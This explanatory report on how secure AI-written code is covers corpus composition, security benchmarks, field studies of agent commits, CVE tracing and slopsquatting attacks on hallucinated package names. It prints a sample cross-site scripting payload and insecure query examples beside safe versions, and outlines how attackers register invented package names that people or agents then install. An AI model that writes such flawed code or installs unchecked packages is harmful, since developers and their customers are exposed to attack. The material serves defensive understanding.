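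Sometimes even the people involved disagree about how much of the code AI wrote. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it with a comment that it was probably AI-generated, which more than 240 users endorsed. The contributor said that AI had only autocompleted some of the code. The commits carry no AI signature, so a dataset based on signatures would record them as human.

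### What could enter a training corpus

Much of the activity on GitHub never produces code that anyone else uses or that a public crawler can collect. In 2025, 81.5% of contributions went to private repositories. A company can still train a model on its own private code.

Many public repositories are close to dormant. The 1.12 billion public contributions of 2025, which include comments, average fewer than three per public repository. Busy projects receive thousands, so a very large number of repositories must have received none. Abandoned code matters little as a dependency, because a flaw does harm only if somebody runs the program. It can still matter as training data, because crawlers copy abandoned projects as readily as active ones.

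The growth in commits probably also overstates the growth in text that a model could learn from, because many commits duplicate or revise existing code. If an agent makes thirty commits while getting one function to work, GitHub's total rises by thirty, but a snapshot of the code contains only one version of the function. Agents may often work this way. Among repositories created in the latest Octoverse year, those with an agent configuration file averaged eight times as many commits as those without, though GitHub warns that the file may not be the cause.

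The Stack v3's crawler saved the equivalent of 57% of the 395 million public repositories that GitHub counted at about the same time, and the training version keeps 44%. A corpus could therefore plausibly include only the latest version of public files that pass the licence and duplicate filters.

The sample used by Horikawa and colleagues is the most relevant to corpora that also require a minimum number of stars. Its projects all date from before April 2020, had at least 100 stars and stayed active throughout. Between June 2025 and August 2026, signed agent commits made up about 6% of all commits and, by the paper's line counts, 5.5% of changed lines. The true share must be higher, because these counts miss unsigned work and leave out Codex altogether. But a corpus also contains older code. The study sampled two earlier periods of the same length, before coding agents were in general use,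 and the signed agent share across all three periods is 2.2%.

AI probably writes a much larger share of the code in new projects. Khosravani and Mockus found that projects tend to adopt agents either at the very start or after years of development. Most repositories that start with an agent will have few stars, so a corpus that requires stars would exclude most of them, while one like The Stack v3 would include them. However, filtering by popularity does not reliably exclude AI code. When GitHub compared public repositories that had pull requests from Copilot's coding agent with a random sample in 2025, the ones with agent work were larger and older and had more stars.

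These shares affect how much compounding decline is possible. In the previous section's invented example of unsafe queries, the models' unsafe share levelled off at 15% when AI wrote half of the corpus. If AI wrote 6%, the unsafe share would level off at about 12.2%, barely above the first model's 12%, and if AI wrote 40%, at about 13.8%. If models amplify flaws at a modest rate like this one, today's mix of human and AI code in established projects would cause little compounding decline, though a corpus made up mostly of recent, unfiltered repositories would cause more.

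The share of public code written by AI is also changing faster than the published corpora are updated. The crawl behind The Stack v3 ended more than a year before agents were starting 40% of pull requests, so training on it exposes a model to very little of the code that agents wrote in 2026.

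## How often AI models write vulnerable code in tests

Researchers can test how securely a model writes code by giving it small programming tasks in which a flaw is easy to make and checking its answers. Pearce and colleagues published the best-known early test of this kind, *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, in 2021, the year GitHub introduced its code-completion assistant Copilot. They studied 1,689 programs that Copilot had written in security-relevant situations and found that about 40% were vulnerable. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) put the rate at around 50% for the C programs and 39% for the Python programs.

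Researchers still quote the 40% figure in 2026, but the product has changed a great deal since it was tested. Majdinasab and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and got about 27%, according to *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*.

### Veracode's test

The best-known recent figures come from the security company Veracode. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) describes a set of 80 tasks. They cover four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses, with five tasks for each combination:

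- SQL injection, the flaw in `find_orders`.
- Cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs code that an attacker supplied.
- Log injection, in which a program copies a user's text into its log without removing line breaks, so that the user can forge log entries.
- Weak cryptography, meaning an encryption method that attackers know how to break.

Each task is a function with some code missing and a comment describing what that code should do. In the report's sample, a Python function opens a database, and the missing code should fetch the record that matches a user's ID. The model can join the ID to the query as text, as `find_orders` does with an email address, or pass the ID separately. The prompt contains only the code and an instruction to fill the gap. Veracode doesn't mention security in the prompt because programmers often don't realise that a request has security implications.

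Veracode then compiles the answer where necessary and runs its own static analysis tool on it. If the tool finds the weakness, the model fails the task. Veracode doesn't check whether the code does what the comment asked, so a model could pass by writing a function that does nothing. The company checked a small subset of answers by hand and found that this was extremely rare.

### A cross-site scripting task

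The task below is a made-up one in Veracode's format, for a page on the small shop's website.

```javascript
function showGreeting(name) {
    const box = document.getElementById("greeting");
    // todo: show "Hello, " and the name in the box
}
```

One way to fill the gap is this line, which would fail:

```javascript
    box.innerHTML = "Hello, " + name;
```

With `innerHTML`, the browser treats the text as HTML, the language of web pages. A name like Maria still displays normally. But if the shop takes the name from the page's web address, an attacker can send Maria a link in which the name is `<img src=x onerror=alert(1)>`. The browser fails to load an image called x and runs the code after `onerror`. That code only opens a message box, but an attacker could use code that reads Maria's orders and sends them elsewhere.

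This line would pass:

```javascript
    box.textContent = "Hello, " + name;
```

The browser now displays whatever it receives as plain characters, so Maria sees a strange greeting and no code runs. Vonk (2026) points out in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that modern web frameworks make text safe this way by default.

The safe line, which uses `textContent`, is wrong if another part of the program has already prepared `name` as HTML, with the surname in bold for example, because the customer would see the formatting codes. A programmer therefore has to know where the value came from to choose correctly. SQL injection is easier to avoid because sending the value separately from the query is correct whatever the value is. Veracode's cross-site scripting and log injection tasks don't include the code that would show where a value came from, and Veracode acknowledges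 that models therefore can't tell which values are dangerous. The models clean a value only occasionally, often because it has a familiar name such as "username".

A low score on these tasks therefore shows that models don't clean values as a precaution. It doesn't show that they can't trace data through a program, although Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) draws that conclusion. A single function contains almost nothing to trace. Mozilla's experience with Claude Mythos Preview suggests that a strong model can trace data through a very large program when asked to look for flaws.

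### Flat until October 2026

Veracode has repeated the test several times. The table shows the share of tasks that models passed, rounded to whole numbers.

| Round | Average | SQL injection | Cryptography | Cross-site scripting | Log injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 55% | 80% | 86% | 14% | 12% |
| Spring 2026 | 55% | 82% | 86% | 15% | 13% |
| July 2026 | 56% | 83% | 87% | 15% | 12% |
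| October 2026 | 62% | 84% | 87% | 18% | 13% |

Models have improved much more at writing code that compiles than at writing secure code. According to Veracode's spring update, the share of answers that compiled had risen from about 50% in 2023 to about 95%. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) describes the 56% as an average over more than 100 models since the programme began. Adding eleven new models hardly changes such an average, so they could be better than earlier models without much effect on it. That doesn't seem to have happened in July. GPT-5.5 led the eleven new models with 68%, the two runners-up scored 62% according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, and six of the others scored between 50% and 53%. The average for the eleven must therefore have been between 54% and 57%.

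The average score first rose clearly in the October round, when Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 44%. The top score rose less than the average. Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, and Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) also gives 72% as the previous year's best, although Veracode (2026) presents the 73% as a record that beats a previous high of 68%. With 80 tasks, each task is worth 1.25 percentage points, so the gain from 72% to 73% is less than one task.

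Vonk, a developer who builds websites with Claude Code, checked the October figures and couldn't reconcile them. The 18 models' scores average 62%, but the scores for the four weaknesses average only about 50%, and those for the four languages about 53%. The three-point gain in cross-site scripting would add less than one point to the total, and the other weaknesses barely moved. The list of models also changed, so some of the rise may come from adding stronger ones.

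The same problem affects the first report. Each weakness accounts for 20 of the 80 tasks, so the four scores should average to the headline figure of 55%, but in July 2025 they averaged 48%. Unequal weighting might explain the gap, as Vonk suggests for October. Until Veracode explains it, the trend within each weakness is more trustworthy than the headline average.

More than half of the July models scored within three points of 50%. If every task counts equally, that is the score of a model that always writes safe queries and uses strong cryptography but never cleans any text. To reach 73%, a model has to pass at least 18 of the 40 tasks on cross-site scripting and log injection, or about 45%, which is far above the average for either weakness. Unless the weighting distorts their scores, the two October leaders have started cleaning text in cases where most models still don't.

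Why some models do better is unclear. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, led in October 2025. GPT-5 scored 70%, while the version without reasoning scored 52%. Veracode suggested that reasoning acts like an internal code review. But its spring update placed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 no higher than the older GPT-4.1, within the margin of error, and by July reasoning models led the rest by only 56% to 51%. Models trained specifically for programming did about as well as general ones, averaging 51% and 52% respectively. Size made almost no difference until October, when large models averaged 55% and small ones 51%, according to Vonk.

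Veracode sells a code scanner, so it has a commercial interest in recommending scanning whether or not the scores improve. It recommended scanning all AI-written code when the scores were flat. After they rose, its October post concluded that a mid-priced model combined with Veracode's scanner is safer than the best model without one, which may well be true.

### Different tasks, different rates

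In the largest test, Tihanyi and colleagues had nine models write about 331,000 C programs and found that at least 62% were vulnerable. Because the sample is so large, the margin of error from random sampling is less than 0.2 percentage points. For a single model tested on Veracode's 80 tasks, the margin is about 11 points either way, assuming the tasks are a random sample of similar ones.

That precision applies only to those models writing C. In C, programmers must manage the computer's memory themselves, and a program that writes past the end of the space it reserved can let an attacker take control. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* cites Kharma and colleagues, who found that models' mistakes in C and C++ mostly concern memory, while those in Python and Java more often concern encryption and web pages. The 62% and Veracode's 45%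 therefore measure largely different mistakes, and the difference between them doesn't mean that one set of models is more prone to mistakes than the other.

Even the same models can get very different scores. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports on a study by Ilya Kabanov that ran four models through 200 tasks from two established security benchmarks. Between 83% and 95% of the answers worked, depending on the model, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to provoke. (Checkmarx, another company that sells security tools, paid for the study but says it didn't design the tests or influence the conclusions.)

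Two of the four models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 68% and 62% in Veracode's test the same month. Part of the gap exists because Kabanov counted only answers that worked. But even if every answer that didn't work had been secure, no model could have scored above 53%, so the rest of the gap must come from the choice of tasks or from how each test measures security.

### From a test score to a real project

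All these tests use tasks that invite a flaw. This makes sense for comparing models, because tasks with no security implications would dilute the differences. But it means that a failure rate of 38% applies to tasks of this kind, not to all AI-written code. Suppose a model writes 1,000 functions for the shop, and 50 of them involve a choice like the ones Veracode tests. At that failure rate, 19 functions would contain a flaw, or 1.9% of the total. That percentage is small, but 19 flaws are still plenty for an attacker.

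The mix of tasks matters as much as their number. Veracode gives its four weaknesses equal weight, but the tasks that can introduce them don't occur equally often in real programs. With the October scores, a program in which 70% of the risky functions are database queries, and 10% belong to each of the other types, would have an expected pass rate of 70%. If 70% of them put text on web pages instead, the rate would be 31%, with no change in the models' behavior. A framework that makes text safe automatically would improve the second figure. A pass rate also doesn't measure severity, so a forged log entry counts the same as a query that exposes every customer's orders.

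Static analysis tools make mistakes too. Veracode chose its four weaknesses partly because its tool detects them accurately, and it relied on the tool without reviewing every answer by hand. The tool follows data between functions but doesn't fully account for the order and conditions in which statements run. It might therefore flag a safe version of `showGreeting` that first rejects any name containing characters other than letters. A tool that looks for one weakness also won't detect others. Vonk gives an example from his own site, where one line uses `innerHTML` because a search library has supposedly already made the text safe. Whether that line is vulnerable depends on the library, so a test on a single function wouldn't reveal it.

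Perhaps the biggest omission is a human baseline, since nobody gave Veracode's 80 tasks to programmers under the same conditions. A person who saw only `showGreeting`, with no mention of security and no sign of where the name comes from, might well use `innerHTML` too. Some experiments have compared people with and without an AI assistant. According to Shukla and colleagues, Perry and colleagues found that the assisted group wrote less secure code and often believed it was secure. *Not All Agents Are Equal* reports that Sandoval and colleagues reached partly conflicting conclusions. Both experiments used early assistants. Test scores are good for ranking models and tracking them over time, but only comparisons with people's code can show whether AI makes software less secure.

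### Repeated revision

Most tests judge a model's first answer, although developers often ask for changes. Shukla and colleagues examined what happens when a model revises code repeatedly and nobody checks the result. They began with ten C and Java samples in which static analysis tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities, including a safe database query and a function for storing passwords. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then revised each sample ten times in a row under each of four kinds of instruction, producing 400 revised samples. After every round, the researchers checked the code with several tools and by hand.

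| Instruction | Vulnerabilities | Of these, critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it faster | 124 | 37 |
| Improve it | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

The average sample had 2.1 vulnerabilities at first and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. The database sample shows how this can happen. After two rounds of being asked only to improve the code, GPT-4o had simplified the query and stopped sending the values separately. By the fourth round, it was building queries by joining pieces of text, as `find_orders` does.

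People most often quote this study for its finding that critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. That number appears in the abstract without the counts behind it. It can't be an increase over the original samples, which had no known vulnerabilities, so it is probably an increase over the first revision.

The rise in the counts also doesn't prove that GPT-4o's code became worse line for line. Requests for new features produce more code, which can contain more flaws. The researchers found that vulnerabilities increased by an average of 14.3% for every 10% increase in complexity. To tell whether the code got worse or only longer, they would have needed to report vulnerabilities per line or have people make the same changes for comparison. Either way, the code's owner is worse off with a longer program that has more vulnerabilities.

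The results for the security instruction are harder to attribute to growth. About 27% of those rounds made the code more secure, mostly within the first three. In later rounds, GPT-4o added needless layers of encryption and validation that contained new flaws, or replaced standard library functions with home-made versions. The instructions never specified what was wrong, and more specific feedback seems to help. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* reports that Copilot fixed up to 55.5% of the weaknesses when Fu and colleagues gave it the warnings from a static analysis tool. The paper's own experiments, on newer models, found that some repairs introduce new weaknesses, especially in code that checks input, but that every method tested could remove SQL injection completely.

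This loop differs from recursive training because GPT-4o's parameters never changed and each chain of revisions started from sound code. It is also a worst case, since a current coding agent can run tests and analysis tools between revisions and a developer can step in. The experiment is better evidence about unattended revision by a 2024 model than about how people work with AI now.

### Agents in whole projects

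Researchers have begun to test AI on entire projects, where a model can trace a value to its source. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) describes several of these tests. In BaxBench, models build the server side of a web application, and experts' attacks are used to check whether it is secure. A.S.E supplies code from projects with documented CVEs. SecureAgentBench and SUSVIBES turn real vulnerability fixes into tasks for coding agents, with separate tests for function and security. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* itself tests agents on realistic projects in seven languages and covers different styles of "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and leave the code to the AI.

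A successful attack leaves little doubt that a flaw is real, so it is stronger evidence than a warning from a static analysis tool. Failed attacks are weaker evidence that code is secure, because it may have a flaw that nobody thought to attack.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, which found that agents write less secure code when the surrounding web application is insecure, also tests agents on real C and C++ projects from CyberGym, a collection of projects with known memory flaws. The agent has to write a missing part of the program where such a flaw once existed. The researchers keep only projects that contain similar code elsewhere, which the agent may use as an example. They prepare two versions of each project, one where the similar code is secure and one where it is insecure. They then run the finished program on inputs known to trigger the original flaw. Because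 the task is the same in both versions, any difference in the results comes from the surrounding code.

Veracode tested functions on their own because it thought a model given existing database queries would probably copy their approach. The results with web applications support this, so a coding agent has no single failure rate.

Whole-project tests still don't compare AI models fairly with people. Tasks built from repaired vulnerabilities cover only code that the project's developers originally wrote insecurely, so those developers would have failed all of them. An agent that failed half the tasks would have done better than they did, but only because the benchmark leaves out the places where they wrote secure code.

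## Whether AI-written code is less secure than human code in real projects

Real projects allow a comparison with human code that laboratory tests lack, because people and coding agents change the same programs and researchers can examine what each adds. But developers don't assign tasks to agents at random, and if they keep the riskier ones for themselves, agents' code will look safer than it would if agents did those too. Researchers also have to determine whether a person or an agent wrote the code, and signatures and coding style only sometimes show this.

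Three large studies make the comparison in different ways.

| Study | How it identifies AI code | What it examines | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Code in the Wild* | Style of the code | Commits to the top 1,000 GitHub repositories, and over 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs | 2022 to mid-2025 |
| *Not All Agents Are Equal* | Agent labels on pull requests | Suspicious patterns in added code, and reverts | December 2024 to July 2025 |
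| Khosravani and Mockus | Signatures in commits | Reverts and later bug fixes | Mainly up to October 2025 |

### Which flaws are more common

*AI Code in the Wild* matched flaws that already had CVE numbers to the vulnerable code and its repaired version, then used a detector to label the code as human or AI-written. The detector attributed less than a quarter of all the vulnerabilities to AI, but 50.7% of those in which a user's text can run as a formula in an exported spreadsheet (CWE-1236) and 43.1% of those in which passwords are stored in a way that lets an attacker test guesses too quickly (CWE-916). The AI and human flaws were about equally severe, with median scores of 7.0 and 7.1 out of 10.

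These percentages depend on a weak detector. In a test on equal numbers of human and AI-written files, it was right 71.8% of the time, which works out to mislabelling about 29% of the human files as AI-written. At that rate, it could label more than a quarter of a project as AI-written when the project contains no AI code. The paper puts AI's contribution to the top repositories at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. The detector may also err more on some types of code, such as spreadsheet exports, which are repetitive whoever writes them and so may look machine-made.

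Even taken at face value, the results don't show that AI code is more vulnerable overall. The detector attributes 25% to 45% of files in the top repositories to AI, depending on the language, but a smaller share of the vulnerabilities. This doesn't show that AI code is safer either, because a CVE published in 2024 can concern code written long before AI assistants existed.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* has much better information about authorship, since each agent pull request names the product that opened it. The study compares these with pull requests that people opened during the same seven months in 810 repositories where agents were also active. It searches the added Python, JavaScript and TypeScript lines for text that suggests one of eight types of weakness, such as a database query built by joining strings. At least one such pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and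 4.6% of the human ones.

Hardcoded passwords and keys were clearly rarer in the agents' work, as were functions that run text as a program. Weak cryptography and cross-site scripting were more common, but there were too few cases to rule out chance. This difference is compatible with the CVE study, whose AI-heavy types also concern cryptography and the handling of users' text.

A text search would flag `find_orders` even if the email address always came from a trusted source, and it can't find a missing login check, because there is no text to match. Small mistakes in the patterns can also have large effects. During development, one pattern wrongly matched ordinary import statements as unsafe file access, which inflated the count for that type about 150-fold until the study's author corrected it.

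The pooled result mostly reflects OpenAI's Codex, which opened 59% of the agent pull requests that the study searched. Only 2.5% of Codex's pull requests contained a suspicious pattern, compared with 9.5% of Claude Code's. But Claude Code's pull requests were much larger than people's, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52, and the difference in suspicious patterns per line between Claude Code and people was negligible. This part of the study included only 241 pull requests from Claude Code.

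On this evidence, agents' code in popular projects is about as secure as people's, though some agents probably write more secure code than others. We can infer little from it about private projects or small ones that nobody reviews. *SWE-chat* concluded from recorded coding sessions that agents introduce more vulnerabilities. Its data is closer to everyday use, but there is little of it for each project. According to *Between the Commits* (2026), half of the 205 repositories in *SWE-chat* have eight recorded sessions or fewer, and 117 have no AI-authored commits.

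### Reverts and later bug fixes

Another approach is to track what happens to code after a project accepts it. If a change causes trouble, developers may revert it (undo it with a new commit) or repair it later.

Khosravani and Mockus compared commits from three agents with human commits in the same projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* followed merged pull requests for 90 days.

| Agent | Unit | Agent's changes reverted | Human changes reverted |
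|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Commits | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | Commits | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | Commits | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| Claude Code | Pull requests | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | Pull requests | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Devin | Pull requests | 14.5% | 11.5% |

The rates for pull requests are much higher partly because a pull request can contain many commits. The method may also inflate them. It looks for revert messages in later commits to the file the pull request changed most, so it may sometimes count the reversal of somebody else's change. The rates for GitHub Copilot and Cursor were close to the human rate, and the small gap for Claude Code's pull requests could be due to chance.

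Low revert rates are evidence that the code works, but only weak evidence that it is secure. The unsafe version of `find_orders` returns the right orders to honest customers, so nobody has a reason to revert it until someone notices the flaw.

In their census, Khosravani and Mockus also try to identify who introduced the bugs that people later fixed. They start from a method called SZZ, which takes the lines that a bug fix changed and uses `git blame` to find which earlier commit last touched them. *Between the Commits* notes that SZZ can pick the wrong commit when an earlier change only reformatted the line or mixed several kinds of work.

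Running `git blame` on tens of millions of fixes would be slow, so the census uses the last commit that changed the same file before each human bug fix. It divides an agent's share of those commits by its share of all commits in the project. The ratio should be about 1 if the agent's work is as buggy as everyone else's. It was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. If Claude Code made 30% of a project's commits, for example, a ratio of 0.33 means it would have made about 10% of the commits that came just before a human bug fix.

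The shortcut matched line-by-line tracing in 99% of 357 test cases on whether an agent or a person was responsible. But the archive is missing between 15% and 46% of the more recent commits, so the commit that appears to come just before a fix often isn't the right one. Khosravani and Mockus call this their weakest quality measure. The measure also counts only fixes by people, so if developers ask Claude Code to repair its own mistakes, those mistakes are left out and the agent looks better than it is. This omission could matter a lot, because more than half of Claude Code's commits in the census mention fixing bugs, compared with 42% of human commits.

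### Leaked passwords and keys

Programs use passwords and digital keys, together called secrets, to access databases and paid services. If a developer writes a secret into a public file, anyone can copy it. Deleting it later doesn't help much, because the project's history keeps the old version of the file.

The findings about secrets seem to conflict. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaks, reported in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code contained secrets, compared with 1.5% of all public commits on GitHub. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, 0.9% of agents' pull requests appeared to contain a password or key, compared with 2.2% of people's.

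Much of the conflict disappears when each agent is counted separately. Claude Code's rate in the pull requests was 3.3%, also above the human rate, although that is only eight pull requests. Codex and Cursor, at 0.5% each, brought the average down. The 3.2% and 3.3% figures are close only by coincidence, since the first is a share of commits and the second a share of pull requests.

The two studies also compare AI with different human work. GitGuardian's baseline includes every public commit, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation. Its comparison also doesn't control for commit size, and longer changes have more lines that could contain a secret. The median pull request is 52 lines for humans and 495 for Claude Code. If every added line had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a secret, whoever wrote it, a 52-line change would contain at least one about 0.5% of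 the time and a 495-line change about 4.8% of the time, so size alone could produce a large gap.

The projects also differ. The pull requests come from repositories with more than 100 stars, where someone usually looks at contributions. GitGuardian searched all of public GitHub, which includes many first projects by people who may not know to keep keys out of their code. Pull requests also capture very little of Claude Code's activity, most of which reaches projects as direct commits.

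GitGuardian warns against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, since developers remain in control. For example, a developer may paste a key into a file and then ask Claude Code to commit everything. Together, the two studies support at most the claim that commits made with Claude Code leak secrets more often than the average public commit. They don't establish that Claude Code would leak more than a person doing the same task, and they give no reason to expect a higher leak rate from every agent.

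### Tracing a CVE to an AI commit

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public list of vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced, run by a university security laboratory. It covers CVEs and other advisories, which are public notices about flaws in particular products. Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* explains how the project finds them. Suppose the small shop's order-lookup package, with `find_orders` inside it, receives a CVE. The tracing would go like this:

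1. The software reads the advisory and follows its links to the commit that repaired the query.
2. It runs `git blame` on the file as it stood before the repair. The line that joins the email address to the query leads back to the commit that added it.
3. It searches that commit for the signature of an AI tool.
4. If it finds one, a language model studies the repair to work out what was wrong, then judges whether the signed commit caused the flaw. The project drops cases in which the commit was probably unrelated.

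The latest published count is 78 cases between May 1, 2025 and March 24, 2026, including 43 of high or critical severity. One early case, with a severity of 9.1 out of 10, was a flaw in a collection of automation workflows that let an attacker read files outside the intended folder.

The project calls its numbers "a strict lower bound" because it depends on signatures, which many AI-written commits lack. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026). OpenClaw relies heavily on AI-written code and has more than 300 advisories, but the project could confirm only about 20 cases because OpenClaw's developers had removed most traces of AI use. Zhao estimates that the true total across open-source software is five to ten times the count,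 or roughly 400 to 700. He extrapolated from a few projects like OpenClaw, and nobody has checked the estimate against a random sample. The count also leaves out closed-source software and flaws without a public fix.

"Strict" is slightly too strong, though, because the language model can misjudge a case and a commit with Claude's signature may contain lines that a person wrote. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for AI agents in security repairs, points out that Git's authorship data is self-declared and that an agent's name can match a human's. The census had this problem with developers called Claude. These errors would make the count too high, but they are probably far fewer than the cases it misses.

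Dividing the count by the number of advisories would also be misleading. The project scanned 46,831 advisories, so 78 cases would be 0.17%, while Claude Code alone accounts for more than 4% of public commits. Zhao told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, 2026) that this would make AI code orders of magnitude safer than human code, which he doesn't find credible. An advisory without a detected AI signature isn't necessarily about human code. The software could trace a known fix for only 24% of the advisories, and dividing by those alone would raise the result to about 0.7%. Many of the advisories also concern code written before coding agents existed, so they can't be meaningfully compared with AI's current share of commits.

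The monthly count rose from six cases in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. This doesn't show that AI code became more vulnerable, because the count also rises when people write more AI code or look harder for flaws. Claude Code was spreading at the time, and OpenClaw alone accounts for about a quarter of the cases. People are also finding more flaws of every kind. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly CVE disclosures doubled in 2026, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is itself changing the pace of discovery.

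### From more flaws to more damage

If AI and human code are about equally secure per line, the amount of code matters more than the difference in security between them. In a hypothetical example, a company writes 20,000 lines of code a month with one vulnerability per thousand lines, or 20 new vulnerabilities a month. Coding agents then raise its output fivefold and lower its vulnerability density by 30%. The company now adds 70 vulnerabilities a month, 3.5 times as many as before (5 × 0.7). Density would have to fall by 80% to keep the monthly number at 20.

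Not all of these vulnerabilities reach customers. Suppose reviewers used to catch half of them but catch only 30% once they have five times as much code to read. Suppose also that the share of missed flaws in programs attackers can reach drops from 80% to 20%, because the agents mostly write internal scripts and experiments.

| Per month | Before agents | With agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 20,000 | 100,000 | 5-fold |
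| Vulnerabilities written | 20 | 70 | 3.5-fold |
| Left after review | 10 | 49 | 4.9-fold |
| Within an attacker's reach | 8 | 9.8 | 1.2-fold |

Under these assumptions, weaker review makes the problem worse, but limited deployment removes most of it. If the company instead deployed the agents' code as widely as its old code, about 39 reachable vulnerabilities would remain, nearly five times as many as before. One can therefore infer little about risk from the 3.5-fold increase without knowing how the company reviews its code and where it runs it.

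In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Copilot's pull requests received an average of 3.6 human reviews each. Claude Code's waited a median of 12.6 hours for their first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents. Only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests had review records in the data, although projects merged most of its pull requests. Some review records may be missing, but many developers probably accepted Codex's work with little or no review. The data doesn't include comparable figures for human pull requests, so it can't show whether people review agents' code less carefully than human code.

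The detailed results in *AI Code in the Wild* give little support to the idea that AI stays out of important code, with the clear exception of configuration files. The paper's abstract says that AI writes mainly tests, documentation and routine code. But its detector labels 34% of core program files as AI-written, compared with 22% of test files and about 10% of configuration files. Attackers could reach 86.8% of the AI-attributed vulnerabilities over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human ones. The detector's errors affect all of these figures, so they are not conclusive.

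*SWE-chat* and the commit studies can't show whether anyone runs the code they examine. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) is more useful because it records whether applications are deployed and audits them for flaws. Attackers may never target a flaw, even if they can reach it. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that attackers had exploited about 1% of the vulnerabilities discovered by AI as of July 2026. That figure covers flaws that AI found, not flaws it wrote, so the rate for AI-written code could be different.

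Reuse, unlike limited deployment, increases the number of vulnerable systems. If one of the company's remaining vulnerabilities is in a package that 1,000 other businesses install, that single entry in the table represents 1,000 vulnerable systems.

### The same flaw in many projects

A flaw can also spread without a shared package, when a model gives many developers nearly the same code. Suppose an attacker needs 40 hours to find a flaw in an online shop and build a working attack, and a program needs one minute to try that attack on another shop. Attacking 1,000 shops takes 40,000 hours if each has a different flaw, but only 40 hours plus about 17 hours of automated attempts if they all share one. A shared flaw therefore makes nearly any shop worth attacking, including small ones, most of which wouldn't justify 40 hours of work.

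Flaws copied from a model's answer are also harder to repair than flaws in a shared package. A flaw in a package can get a single CVE number, which automatic tools can use to warn everyone who has the affected version installed. If 1,000 shops each have their own copy of a model's answer, there is no common maintainer and no version number to check. One shop may fix its copy without the other 999 learning that they have the same problem.

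It is still unclear how often AI models put the same insecure code into different projects. *AI Code in the Wild* doesn't count the insecure templates it reports or the projects that contain them. In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, Zhao also blames shared models for the same bugs appearing across projects, again without a count. Neither source compares this with how often people repeat insecure code. Programmers copied insecure examples from tutorials and question-and-answer sites long before they had AI. A proper test would therefore take flawed functions written by people and by models, and measure how many unrelated projects contain a close match to each.

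Such a test should probably also assess each agent separately, because some mistakes are more common in one agent's code than in another's. Hardcoded passwords and keys, for example, appeared in 0.5% of Codex's pull requests and 3.3% of Claude Code's. But an agent used by millions of people can repeat the same mistake across many projects. Attackers and defenders can both search public code for a known bad template, but defenders then have to reach the owner of every copy, including copies in projects that nobody maintains any more.

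## Hallucinated package names and the attackers who register them

In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that models invent, and people or agents install the attacker's code themselves. The attacker therefore doesn't have to find a flaw and write an attack for it, as they would to exploit a flaw that a model has repeated in many projects.

### From a plausible name to an attack

A package hallucination is a model's reference to a software package that does not exist. One example comes from Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to set up OpenTelemetry, a toolkit for monitoring programs, and its code loaded `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, which exists, and `@opentelemetry/auto`, which doesn't. There are 170 real packages whose names begin with `@opentelemetry/`, so the short name looks right. (Only the owner of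 that prefix can publish under it, so this particular name is no use to an attacker.)

A model generates a package name one token at a time and can't check it against the registry unless it has a lookup tool. Training makes text that resembles real code more probable, including made-up package names that follow the usual conventions. Random sampling isn't the main cause of these errors, since models invented slightly more packages when researchers restricted them to their most probable tokens. The made-up name is often the one the model finds most probable, so the model tends to produce it repeatedly.

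Suppose the developer of the small shop asks a model for code that prints parcel labels, and the answer includes a command to install a package whose name the model invented. Normally the installation fails and the developer looks for something else. But an attacker may have asked the same model similar questions a month earlier, noticed the name and registered it. The installation then succeeds, and the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer, where it can read passwords and keys. The attacker has had no contact with the shop or the company that makes the model. Uploading to npm or PyPI is free, and neither reviews a newcomer's first package. Churilov's search for invented names across five models cost about $1,160 in model fees.

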